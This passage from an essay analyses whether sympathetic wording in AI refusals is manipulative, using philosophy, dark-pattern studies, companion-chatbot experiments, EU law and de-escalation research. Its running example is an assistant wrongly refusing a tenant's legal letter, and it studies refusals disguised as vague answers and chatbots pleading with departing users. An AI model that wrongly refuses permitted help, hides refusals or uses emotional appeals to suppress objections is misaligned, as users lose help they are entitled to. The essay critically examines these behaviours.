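Shlomo Cohen doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), he treats it as a cluster concept, so cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. He thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing one person as operating another like a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the features that he thinks make this comparison apt. The table applies them to wording C under two assumptions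 about the developer.

| Feature | The developer wants fewer complaints | The developer wants to be kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to work the person like a mechanism | Yes | No |
| Gets into the person's head | Yes, if it studied what quiets people | Hardly |
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | Yes, the wish not to seem rude | Not deliberately |
| Is not transparent | Yes, the sympathy hides its purpose | No, or only in minor ways |
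| Has effects the person doesn't want | Yes, if the tenant gives up | Yes, if the tenant gives up |
| Differs from what one would expect in the situation | Not much, since people often soften refusals | Not much |

On this view, the same sentences are fairly manipulative in one case and barely manipulative in the other, with many degrees in between. This seems more realistic than a yes-or-no answer, because many developers presumably want both to be kind and to have fewer complaints, and they fall somewhere in the middle.

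How manipulative an influence is doesn't determine how wrong it is, though. Cohen argues that manipulation doesn't always involve deception, exploitation, disrespect for autonomy or any other single feature that could make it wrong. He also calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when argument would fail or make matters worse. Suppose someone asks an assistant about an embarrassing rash and it declines to diagnose it. A sympathetic sentence or two might keep them from feeling foolish, so that they go to see a doctor. The sympathy affects their feelings without giving them any information about rashes, but blaming anyone for it would be absurd. This is the best case for calling softened refusals manipulative but innocent. Making it means accepting the first half of premise 4 of the charge, that this sort of influence is manipulation, and rejecting the second, that it is presumptively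 wrong.

The defence works less well for the tenant, because friction with an assistant that has misread the law is how the mistake comes to light, whereas friction between two colleagues at lunch does neither of them any good. Cohen can accept this, since he thinks that whether manipulation is wrong depends on the facts. But then calling something manipulation does little to settle whether it is wrong. As the encyclopedia remarks about neutral definitions generally, we still have to ask what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

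Sophie Gibert's answer, also reported there, is that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The tenant may well have a right not to be deceived about whether the decision can change, but it is harder to believe that she has a right to a refusal worded coldly enough to make her argue.

### Softening that nobody intended

A model can learn to soften refusals even if nobody involved was thinking about complaints. If raters comparing two refusals of the same request tend to prefer the apologetic one, training on their choices will make the assistant apologise more often. Alternatively, a company might test several wordings on its users and keep the one with the highest satisfaction score. A low score is a kind of objection, so the company has selected for fewer objections, whether or not it thought of the scores that way.

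It is unclear how often this happens. OpenAI explicitly asked for apologies in its 2024 rule, and several of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored blunt refusals higher in some cases. But raters' preferences shape much of how assistants talk, so they probably affect at least some refusals.

If the warm wording won because it made people drop their objections, then the assistant uses it because it has that effect. We would call a man manipulative if his pleasant manner had the same explanation. In the assistant's case, though, perhaps nobody wanted the effect. If so, nobody tried to lead the tenant astray, and nobody acted manipulatively towards her under Noggle's 1996 definition or those by Hanna and Renzo, all of which require an intention.

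Noggle has a good reason for insisting on intention. He thinks it is pointless to forbid manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it, and each of us is best placed to know our own intentions. Because outsiders find intentions so hard to judge, he would rather have people examine their own and feel guilty than have others blame them. This advice doesn't suit a company that trains a model. Its engineers could examine their intentions and find only a wish to be polite. They would have to run an experiment to learn how the wording affects objections.

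The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses other philosophers who have relaxed the requirement. Kate Manne describes Joan, who showers expensive gifts on relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend this. Joan presumably has some motive, however deeply buried, but it isn't clear that a model has one. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. Her version fits the developer better, if wanting good scores counts as wanting something from the users.

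Barnhill's early draft specifies that the manipulator acts intentionally, but the definition she published in 2014, as the encyclopedia quotes it, doesn't mention intention. Taken literally, the later version could apply to a model that nobody meant to make persuasive. It could also apply to a receptionist so charming that patients forget to query their bills, though it seems unfair to call that manipulation.

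Some philosophers say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". That may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the developer has done anything wrong.

### Carelessness

Michael Klenk approaches the problem from what the manipulator fails to do. A persuader wants you to change your mind because you see a reason to. A manipulator may happen to give you reasons, but only if they work. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk sets out two conditions that a careful influencer meets:

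1. If a method did not reveal to the person her reasons for doing what the influencer wants, the influencer would choose a different method.
2. If the influencer chooses a method, it does reveal those reasons.

Anyone who breaks either condition is manipulating. A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes the person more likely to act on good reasons because she recognises them. A picture or a show of emotion can do this as well as an argument can, so warm wording may do it too.

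Whether wording C meets the conditions depends on what the developer wants from the user. If it only wants her not to feel rebuked, the sympathy gives her a reason not to, because it indicates that her request caused no offence. But a developer that optimises satisfaction wants her to be content with the refusal. The warm sentences give her no reason to be, and she has a very good reason not to be, since the refusal is wrong. The developer kept the wording because the scores went up, and would have kept it whether or not the people giving those scores had any reason to be satisfied. It never checked whether wrongly refused users had stopped objecting. By Klenk's standard, it is manipulating those users, even if nobody at the company thought about complaints.

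D is easier to defend. It meets both conditions if the developer added warmth because calmer users are more likely to read the explanation and accept the invitation to reply, and would remove the warmth if that weren't true.

These questions are easier to answer than questions about motives. Klenk suggests that investigators could build causal models of what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. For a company, the evidence might include which wordings it tested, what it measured, and why it rejected the others. The evidence wouldn't have to show that the company cared deeply about the tenant's heating. In Klenk's example of acceptable influence, a marketer's poster lists the real benefits of a new medicine, and the marketer needn't care about the lives of everyone who walks past.

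A drawback of this approach is that it counts a great deal of behavior as manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other and that parents manipulate small children, often quite properly. He thinks manipulation is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion instead. So the case against C also needs an argument that someone refused help with a legal right is owed reasons. That seems correct for the tenant, but it is less obvious for someone who asked for a rude limerick and received an apologetic refusal.

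Noggle's 1996 paper contains the beginnings of a reply, that carelessness is a separate fault from manipulation. He considers a racist who stirs up fears that he sincerely thinks are justified. Noggle doesn't regard him as a manipulator, because being wrong about what people ought to feel is a different vice from trying to lead them astray. What the racist does may still be worse than manipulation. Similarly, somebody who passes on a false rumour without checking it is irresponsible but hasn't lied. On this view, the developer that never looked for lost objections has been negligent towards its users rather than manipulative.

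Klenk's own comparison of manipulation to bullshit supports this reply. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk produced without regard for whether it is true, and he distinguished it from lying. If careless talk needs a separate name from deceitful talk, careless influence may need its own name too.

Whether a company is accused of manipulation or negligence affects how it can defend itself. It can truthfully answer a charge of manipulation by saying that nobody meant to mislead anyone, and the argument may end there. That is no defence against a charge of negligence, which the company can answer only by finding out what its wording does. Once it knows, the two charges become more alike. If a test showed that wording C stopped wrongly refused users from objecting, and the company kept it for the sake of the scores, it could no longer claim ignorance. Baron would call that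 reckless, and even by Noggle's definition the company would be innocent of manipulation only if it sincerely believed that those users were better off not objecting.

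## Comparison with dark patterns

In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) recounts how other researchers have since extended his list of tricks. Roughly, a dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. The term usually applies to screens and buttons rather than sentences, but if softened refusals fit this description, critics can draw on more than a decade of research and some existing law.

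Experts disagree about whether the designer of a dark pattern has to intend its effect. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which studies how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, defines a dark pattern as deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and part of the interface. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) also uses intention to separate dark patterns from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs that come from inexperience. On that view, an apology that a model happened to pick up in training is at worst an anti-pattern. The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020, which stops companies from using dark patterns to obtain consent, gives less weight to motives and defines a dark pattern by whether the interface has the substantial effect of impairing people's autonomy or choice.

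### Shame, emotional appeals and obstruction

"Confirmshaming" is Brignull's name for wording that shames people out of declining. A shop might offer a discount in exchange for an email address and label the decline button "No thanks, I prefer to waste money". Wording C of the rent letter does nearly the opposite by assuring the tenant that nobody thinks badly of her. A refusal that scolds is closer to confirmshaming, because anyone who argues with it has to do so just after the assistant has called them dishonest.

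Warm wording could still become confirmshaming if a company built it into the controls so that the tenant had to be rude to appeal. For example, wording C might appear above two buttons, "Thanks for trying" and "I don't accept your apology", with only the second leading to an appeal.

Other emotional appeals are harder to classify. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) considers a program that asks people to donate if they enjoy using it. Some users may feel ashamed of not paying, but the paper doesn't count the request as a dark pattern, because its purpose is obvious and it hides no manipulation. Yet the purpose of the shop's button is just as obvious. The difference may instead be that the button misdescribes the choice, since people who keep their email address private don't prefer to waste money, whereas the donation request is accurate. By that standard, "I'm so sorry" would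 be harmless, but "I really wish I could" would be questionable if it led the tenant to think the assistant had no choice.

The third relevant kind is obstruction, which *Deception at Scale* (2025) describes as making something unnecessarily difficult to discourage people from doing it. Colin Gray and colleagues sorted the dark patterns from 11 earlier lists into five broad strategies, including obstruction. A typical example is a subscription that customers can start online but cancel only by phone.

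The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction, such as needless forms and waiting times, between people and what they want or are entitled to. Sludge doesn't require a bad motive, because a pointless form can stay in use for years out of habit. The term therefore fits the case of a company that never thought about how people would contest its assistant's refusals. Some friction is justified, though. In wordings B and D, the assistant asks the tenant to paste in the law, which takes effort but gives the assistant the information it needs to correct itself.

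Sunstein counts lost time, lost money and humiliation among the burdens of sludge. The warm sentences in C take a few seconds to read and may make the exchange less humiliating, so by themselves they add very little sludge and may even remove some.

### Mild and aggressive designs

A design doesn't have to annoy people to influence them. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered a data protection and identity theft plan to Americans taking an online survey. Participants learned only at the end that the plan was fictitious. The control group could simply accept or decline.

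In the mild version, the button for accepting was labeled "recommended" and the other button said only "other options". People who still wanted to decline then had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data. In the aggressive version, they also had to sit through screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question. The table shows the rounded results from slides Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator.

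| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit the survey count as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The difference between the two columns implies that roughly a tenth of the people who saw the aggressive version abandoned the survey. Luguri and Strahilevitz report a strong backlash against this version but not against the mild one, even though the mild one more than doubled the acceptance rate. The mild version worked particularly well on less educated people. A developer therefore can't conclude that its wording has no effect on users just because they aren't angry.

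Their second experiment compared individual tactics. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, and emotionally loaded language worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act immediately did not help. In both experiments, the price of the plan stopped mattering once dark patterns were used. Price also made no detectable difference to the apology's success on eBay, though the two studies are too different to establish a common cause.

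Loaded language is the tactic most like wording C, but we can't infer from these figures how well C would work. The mild version added a step as well as loaded words, and it encouraged people to accept something they hadn't asked for, whereas the tenant has already asked for her letter and knows she wants it.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) comes closer than any other study to measuring how a chatbot's display of feeling changes what users do next. It covers AI companions, which are apps that people talk to as friends or partners. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

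Five of the apps answered 374 of 1,000 goodbyes with an emotional appeal. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation. None of its 200 replies contained an emotional appeal, which suggests that companion apps can let people leave without one.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye to it. It replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five appeals taken from the apps. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same appeals or a neutral farewell. They rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to criticise it to others. The table combines the average results.

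| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
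| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The most effective reply was also one of the least resented. People stayed to find out what the companion wanted to say, and they were no more inclined to leave the app or complain about it than people who read the neutral farewell. The plea "I exist solely for you" appeals most to emotion, so it is the closest to wording C. It produced the smallest increase in messages and a lot of resentment.

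De Freitas and colleagues expected curiosity to explain much of the effect, and it did for the promise of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five appeals, since some wrote back to protest. Guilt explained none of the effect. A chatbot that expresses feelings therefore doesn't necessarily make people meek, because they can respond to an appeal they find clingy by arguing. But the companion was trying to stop people from doing something, whereas the sympathy in wording C doesn't press the tenant to do anything.

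The study also offers evidence on whether people are polite to software, which the theory of face leaves open. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user kept writing after an appeal. In 42.8% of them, the user answered politely, and a few tried to comfort the companion. However, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. Politeness affected their wording more than their intentions. A tenant might similarly thank the assistant for its sympathy and still object by pasting in the statute.

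The size of these effects is hard to interpret. The ordinary farewell gave people nothing to respond to, so some of the extra messages would probably have followed any question or unfinished remark, manipulative or not. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and may not have been in a hurry to leave. The appeals also prolonged conversations, whereas dampening objections would shorten them.

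A third experiment found that the promise of "one more thing" had the same effect after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so people didn't need to know the companion well for it to work. The HBS AI Institute, announcing a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on users not seeing the message's purpose, which supports applying the hidden-influence account to it.

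### How a softened refusal compares

Companion apps earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so they benefit when people stay longer. The developer in the rent letter example gains less when a user doesn't object, because it avoids an argument and perhaps a low rating but doesn't learn about its mistake. An insurer whose assistant turns down claims has a stronger motive to discourage objections, since each one that a policyholder drops may save it a payment. The same words of regret therefore deserve more suspicion when they come from the insurer.

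The influence in C may be hidden in the same way as the companion's, because users can't see why the developer chose the words. But a dark pattern doesn't have to be concealed, as confirmshaming shows, so a critic can't base the case on this similarity alone.

C differs most from the standard examples in leaving the user's options unchanged. A cancellation line with a long queue makes leaving harder for everybody, including customers who are determined to leave. The warm sentences add no steps, so a tenant who wants to argue can do so as quickly as she could under wording A. Any extra difficulty comes from how she feels about arguing.

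There is also no public evidence that a developer chose apologetic refusals because they reduced objections. OpenAI's 2024 training rules required apologies, but they do not show that the company measured the effect on complaints. De Freitas and colleagues call the companions' appeals a dark pattern, yet they leave open whether the appeals come from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common they are. Under the stricter definition in *DECEPTICON*, the researchers would first have to show that somebody intended the effect. C would satisfy even the strict definition if a company tested it, saw legitimate objections fall and kept it for that reason.

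### With and without a way to appeal

Wording C doesn't mention recourse, but the screen around it might. If a link marked "Ask for another decision" appears under every refusal, the tenant knows that the refusal isn't final and can contest it without arguing with the assistant that was just nice to her. The warmth might still reduce the number of people who click, but only by changing their mood or what they believe about the decision.

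Without the link, the tenant can still type a reply, but she has no indication that replying might work and no way to request a human review. This is a form of obstruction, or at least sludge. The warmth doesn't cause it, since a tenant who received wording A on the same screen would have the same problem, but it may make the obstruction less noticeable. A curt refusal with no way to appeal looks like bad service, whereas a kind one can give the impression that someone has already done all they could.

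Adding the link could increase dampening and still be an improvement. Suppose 30% of wrongly refused users would appeal through it under wording A and 20% under C, so the warmth reduces appeals by ten percentage points. Without the link, perhaps only 3% would object even under A. A developer who wants to hear about its mistakes should therefore add the link before worrying about the apology.

### Refusals that look like answers

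An apology at least makes the refusal clear, but users may not recognize a vague partial answer as a refusal. The tenant might get a page of sensible advice about writing to landlords but not the notice itself. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues disliked this kind of refusal least.

To object to a wrong refusal, the tenant has to notice it, suspect that it is wrong, and find a way to say so. Wording C might weaken her suspicion or her willingness to speak, but it makes the refusal clear. The vague answer can keep her from realising that the assistant has decided anything. This resembles what Gray and colleagues call sneaking, which means hiding or delaying important information. Hidden information was also among the most effective tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, while loaded language worked only moderately well.

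A refusal that looks like help could do a tenant more harm than an open refusal. A tenant who knows the assistant has refused can go to an advice service, but one who thinks she has received help may write a polite letter based on the advice, assume it counts as notice, and stop paying rent. If the letter doesn't meet the legal requirements, she will be in arrears.

Some users would see that the notice was missing and ask for it, and the assistant might then refuse openly or write it. Vague answers are also often just poor answers. Partial help isn't deceptive if the assistant says what it is leaving out. "I won't draft the notice, but here is some general advice" would be enough, even without an apology.

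### What EU law requires

Two European laws prohibit certain kinds of manipulation online. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from creating or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate the people who use them. It also bars interfaces that "materially" distort or impair people's capacity for free and informed choice in other ways.

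Most softened refusals probably fall outside this rule. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An assistant that answers one person in private doesn't obviously do that, although an assistant built into a social network might count as part of the network's interface. The rule's second paragraph excludes practices already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law, the GDPR. The directive covers most dealings between companies and consumers, and has its own tests for misleading and aggressive practices. In July 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted that the EU still had no official definition of dark patterns outside online platforms. The European Commission was then consulting on a new law that might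 address them.

Where Article 25 does apply, C would violate it most clearly if "I really wish I could" deceived users about whether the decision could change. The broader clause on impairing decisions doesn't mention intention, so a platform couldn't defend itself just by saying it meant to be kind. But someone would have to show that the warmth materially affected users' decisions, and nobody has yet run that experiment. D would be hard to condemn because it gives the user a reason to check and a way to object.

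Article 5 of the AI Act covers AI systems generally, whether or not they belong to a platform. Its first prohibition, in Article 5(1)(a), has several conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
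- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An apology that everyone can read isn't subliminal, so C would have to be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. That is plausible if the developer chose C to stop people from objecting, but much less so if the developer only wanted to be polite. Under the act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, but it is unclear whether it must intend the manipulation. If warmth does reduce legitimate objections, some users decide to give up when they otherwise would not have. It is less certain that the warmth appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, because C leaves them as well informed as A does.

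Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the companions' appeals fit the act's description of manipulative techniques, but an extra minute of conversation is hardly significant harm. Losing help with one letter usually isn't either, since the tenant can get help elsewhere. An assistant that turned down valid insurance claims would come closer to meeting the condition if people went without treatment because they didn't appeal.

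Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A tenant too poor to pay for legal advice might qualify as vulnerable, but the apology would also have to exploit her poverty, and C is equally warm to everyone. The vague answer would be easier to challenge under Article 5(1)(a) if the developer had designed it to conceal refusals. It would then be deceptive, and a tenant who stopped paying rent because of it could lose her home.

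## Comparison with de-escalation scripts

Shops, airlines and hospitals train their staff in what to say to people who are angry or upset. Softened AI refusals often contain the same phrases, and hardly anyone calls a receptionist manipulative for using them. But "On Cooling the Mark Out", Erving Goffman's well-known 1952 paper on why organisations console people, begins with con men who console their victims so that they won't complain.

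### Cooling the mark out

*On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) describes how American confidence tricksters cheated a victim, whom they called the mark. They let him win a little money in a game he believed they had fixed in his favour, persuaded him to stake more, and then took it all in a supposed accident. They expected him to go home quietly, but some marks wanted to go to the police, which the tricksters called squawking. To prevent this, one of the gang sometimes stayed behind as the "cooler" and consoled the mark until he accepted the loss.

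Goffman thought that the lost money explained only part of the mark's anger. The mark had seen himself as a shrewd man and now has proof that he is an easy victim. The cooler relieves this humiliation by giving him a more bearable way to see himself and some advice on how to take a loss, but the gang keeps the money.

Goffman found people doing similar work in respectable places. A restaurant hostess pacifies customers whom the waitress has offended, and a store manager listens patiently to a complaint because people tend to calm down once they have had their say. Other institutions offer a substitute, as when a medical school steers a failing student towards dentistry. Some stall until the person has got used to the idea of losing. Senior people who deliver bad news often present themselves as merely carrying out a decision made elsewhere, and "I really wish I could" has much the same effect.

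Goffman says that people need consoling even when their expectations were reasonable and the other side acted in good faith. The rent letter is such a case, since the tenant reasonably expected a letter and the developer wanted her to have one. Wording C consoles her for not getting it.

The comparison is weaker on humiliation. The mark's opinion of himself has collapsed, whereas the tenant mainly wants her heating repaired. If Goffman is right about how consolation works, it should have more effect on users who feel that the refusal reflects badly on them, such as someone who has asked an embarrassing medical question.

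Goffman also noticed that coolers in service jobs justify their work by telling themselves that customers didn't really need the service and complain out of bad temper. A developer could easily come to think this way about users who object to refusals, because it is true of some of them.

He still thought the work was unpleasant, because it is hard to be indifferent to someone's suffering "when he brings his suffering right to your door". A clerk who feels bad about a customer has some reason to look at the decision again. When a program consoles the tenant instead, nobody at the company has to face them, so this small check on mistakes disappears.

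### What the scripts are for

A typical customer-service script has five steps. The table gives the purpose of each and how much of it remains in wording C.

| Step | Purpose | Wording C |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | Find out what went wrong and let the customer say it | Mostly dropped, since the reply asks the tenant nothing |
| Acknowledge | Show an understanding of the problem and how it feels | Kept: "Three weeks without heating sounds miserable" |
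| Apologise | Express regret and perhaps accept blame | Partly kept, as regret without any admission of fault |
| Explain | Tell the customer why it happened | Dropped |
| Offer a remedy | Put the problem right or say who can | Dropped |

Wording D restores the last two steps, although its explanation is false.

*Complaint De-Escalation Strategies on Social Media* (Herhausen, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a good reply to a passenger who missed a connection because the airline changed her first flight. The employee apologizes, repeats what happened, asks her to send details in a private message and promises to find a solution. Without the request for details and the promise, the reply would be much like wording C.

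Protocols for people in crisis follow a deliberate order. In the Behavioral Change Stairway Model, which police negotiators use and Herhausen and colleagues draw on, the negotiator listens, shows empathy and builds a relationship before trying to change what the person does. Negotiators used to start with the problem. In 1997 the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit recognised that they had to calm strong emotions first, because someone in that state can't take in a solution. Clinical staff follow a similar order with an agitated patient. They listen, name what the patient seems to feel, explain any limits and offer a choice.

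In these protocols, calming the person is preparation for dealing with the problem. Wording C calms the tenant and then stops, which would not satisfy the protocols. A defender could reply that C is only the assistant's first message and that the tenant is free to continue, but nothing in C suggests that there is anything more to discuss.

Service staff also usually start the script after a customer has complained, so the company has at least heard the complaint. An assistant that softens a refusal consoles the user before she has objected. In this respect it is closer to Goffman's cooler, who stays behind to console the mark in case he is thinking of going to the police.

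De-escalation scripts also protect human staff, such as nurses and shop assistants, by calming people who may be about to shout or throw things. A chatbot doesn't need this protection, so the case for its warmth depends on what the warmth does for the user.

### Calming angry customers

Herhausen and colleagues tested two parts of the script, active listening and empathy, on complaints posted on social media. They used three collections of real exchanges in which a customer complained, the firm replied and the customer responded. They measured anger by the share of words such as "furious" in the complaint, and empathy by the share of words in the reply that appeared on a list of 112 words and phrases. They measured active listening by how closely the reply matched the customer's use of small words such as pronouns and negations. The outcome was whether the customer then expressed gratitude.

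The table gives the results for angry complaints. Each percentage is the increase in the odds of a grateful response per additional percentage point of active listening or empathy.

| Source of the complaints | Exchanges | Active listening | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 German service firms, Facebook | 682 | 17% | 38% |
| A large American airline, Facebook | 5,068 | 3% | 11% |
| A British retailer, Twitter | 564 | 14% | 90% |

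Besides sympathy, the empathy list includes "you are right", "our mistake", and words beginning with "fix" and "resolv". Some customers may have been grateful because the firm admitted fault or promised to sort things out, and an assistant using wording C does neither. The researchers counted apologies separately. Replies with an apology had 22% higher odds of a grateful response at the airline, but apologies had no reliable effect in the other two collections. These results are about as mixed as those from eBay and Uber.

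The researchers also ran experiments in which the firm fixed nothing. In one, 315 people imagined that an airline had delayed their flight and mislaid a suitcase, and that they had posted an angry complaint. The airline's reply only asked them to send a private message. On a seven-point scale, how worked up they felt fell by 0.73 points after a neutral version of the reply, 1.13 after one with more active listening, and 1.27 after one with more empathy. In a later experiment with 851 people, average gratitude among those with an angry complaint was 2.76 out of 7 after a neutral reply and 4.04, roughly the midpoint of the scale, after the most empathetic one.

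This is good evidence that warm wording calms people who still have a problem, but much weaker evidence about whether they drop their complaints, which the researchers didn't measure. The real exchanges don't show this either, because they include only customers who wrote back. The airline received 18,576 complaints in a year and answered 9,642 of them, and only 5,068 of those customers replied. The researchers corrected for this statistically when they estimated gratitude, but a customer who didn't reply may have been satisfied or may have given up.

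Of the 500 customers asked whether they had flown with the airline again, 127 answered. Among those who had expressed gratitude, 82% had flown again, compared with 34% of the others. Grateful customers may have had smaller problems, so this doesn't show that the airline's tone brought them back.

The American Marketing Association's *How Companies Can De-Escalate Angry Customer Complaints on Social Media* (2022), a version of the research for managers, suggests that many attempts to put things right fail because the company hasn't dealt with the customer's anger. Negotiators give the same reason for calming people first. The research article also offers a less attractive reason, which is that listening and empathy can reduce anger after a complaint, "at least partially replacing those more cost-intensive approaches", meaning refunds and discounts. It also recommends building empathetic words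 into automatic replies. A firm that followed this advice in order to pay fewer refunds would be doing what Goffman described.

### Respect and unwelcome decisions

People accept decisions that go against them more readily if they think the process was fair. Psychologists call this the fair-process effect, and *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews about three decades of research on it. It matters especially that people can tell their side of the story, which these researchers call voice, and that the person hearing it is polite and respectful. Even defendants who receive long prison sentences think better of the authorities if they consider the process fair. According to the researcher David Rottman, quoted in a special issue of the American judges' journal *Court Review*, a sense of fair process is by far the strongest predictor of public confidence in courts.

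The effect extends to what people do. MacCoun describes a study of disputes in American federal courts, where both sides had to go through arbitration but could reject the result. Whether they accepted it was more closely associated with how fair the procedure had seemed than with how much they were awarded. Another study surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. How their employer had treated them when dismissing them was the best predictor of whether they brought a wrongful dismissal claim, ahead of how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure workers felt they were treated honestly and with respect.

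The survey does not show whether the workers who didn't claim had good cases. If their cases were good, the respectful employers saved money at the expense of people they had wronged.

The two main explanations of the effect have different implications for AI refusals. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argue that people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are valued members of a group. On this account, an assistant has less influence than a judge or a manager, because a user has little reason to think a chatbot's manners reflect her standing in society. Lind and Kees van den Bos add that people use the fairness of a process to judge an authority when they can't judge the outcome. A tenant who doesn't know the law is in this position, so she might take the assistant's kindness as a sign that it has treated her properly.

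In an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair no matter how good the trial had been. By analogy, warm wording should have little effect on a tenant who has just read the statute, so the people at risk are again those who are in the right but don't know it.

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because the desire for respect that helps people live with unwelcome decisions also makes them easier to exploit. He cites Goffman's essay and adds some examples of his own. In one, two lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, and she then accepted the settlement. In another,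 an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions.

The judge's conduct is hard to condemn without knowing whether the settlement was good. The litigant may have wanted to be heard more than she wanted a larger sum. The executive's question is more troubling, because he wanted fewer contested claims and MacCoun doesn't report him showing any interest in whether they were valid.

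An experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley shows that a procedure can seem fairer to people who give their opinion, even when their opinion changes nothing. An experimenter set students a demanding amount of work. Some had no say in it. Others gave their opinion first, and the experimenter then set a workload closer to what they wanted. A third group was told that the decision was final, gave their opinion anyway, and heard the experimenter repeat the decision in a "calm and reassuring tone". The third group considered the procedure fairer than the group with no say did, but less fair than the group that had influenced its workload did. They also felt that they had more control than the students with no say felt they had, although they had been told that the decision was final.

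This is a warning about wordings B and D as well as C. B and D invite the tenant to paste in the law, but if the assistant always repeats its first answer, the invitation makes her feel heard without giving her any chance to change that answer. It might pacify her more effectively than sympathy would.

### Whether respect is a sign of a good decision

The obvious reply to MacCoun is that respectful procedures are often better ones. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who first documented the fair-process effect, thought people cared about fair procedures because these tend to produce fair outcomes. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* sets out an argument that people use what they know of a court's procedures to estimate how likely the court is to have found the truth. On this view, someone who accepts a decision after a respectful hearing is drawing a sensible conclusion from limited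 evidence.

A judge who lets both sides speak learns facts she would otherwise miss. Recordings of medical appointments showed that primary care physicians who had never been sued by a patient spent longer with patients, explained more and did more to encourage them to talk than those who had been sued. The recordings showed no such difference among surgeons. Perhaps the primary care patients were too fond of their doctors to sue, but doctors who listen may also make fewer mistakes.

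A respectful procedure can also encourage people to voice disputes. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced informal arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its courts. Instead, the share of cases that the two sides settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, and many more people had a hearing. The most common reason they gave was wanting to tell their side of the story. Wording D might work the same way. A tenant who gets a kind reply and a simple way to respond might object when she would otherwise have closed the window.

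The procedures that people consider fairest aren't always the most accurate. Most of Thibaut and Walker's participants preferred the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own case. In their experiments, this system produced a more biased selection of facts than one in which a neutral investigator gathered the evidence.

The reply also assumes that someone who treats people respectfully also handles their case carefully. This is often true of people, since a clerk who takes the trouble to be kind has probably read the file too. But a developer can make an assistant's tone warmer without improving its legal reasoning, so a tenant who judges the assistant as they would a clerk may trust its reasoning too much.

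### A person in danger and a tenant

Suppose someone tells an assistant that she wants to die and asks how many of her tablets it would take. The assistant declines, says it is sorry she is in such pain, and gives her the number of a crisis line. The warm wording may well make her less likely to argue, but that is no objection to it, because the refusal is right and she needs to be calmer to make the call. If she recovers, she will probably be glad the assistant spoke to her that way.

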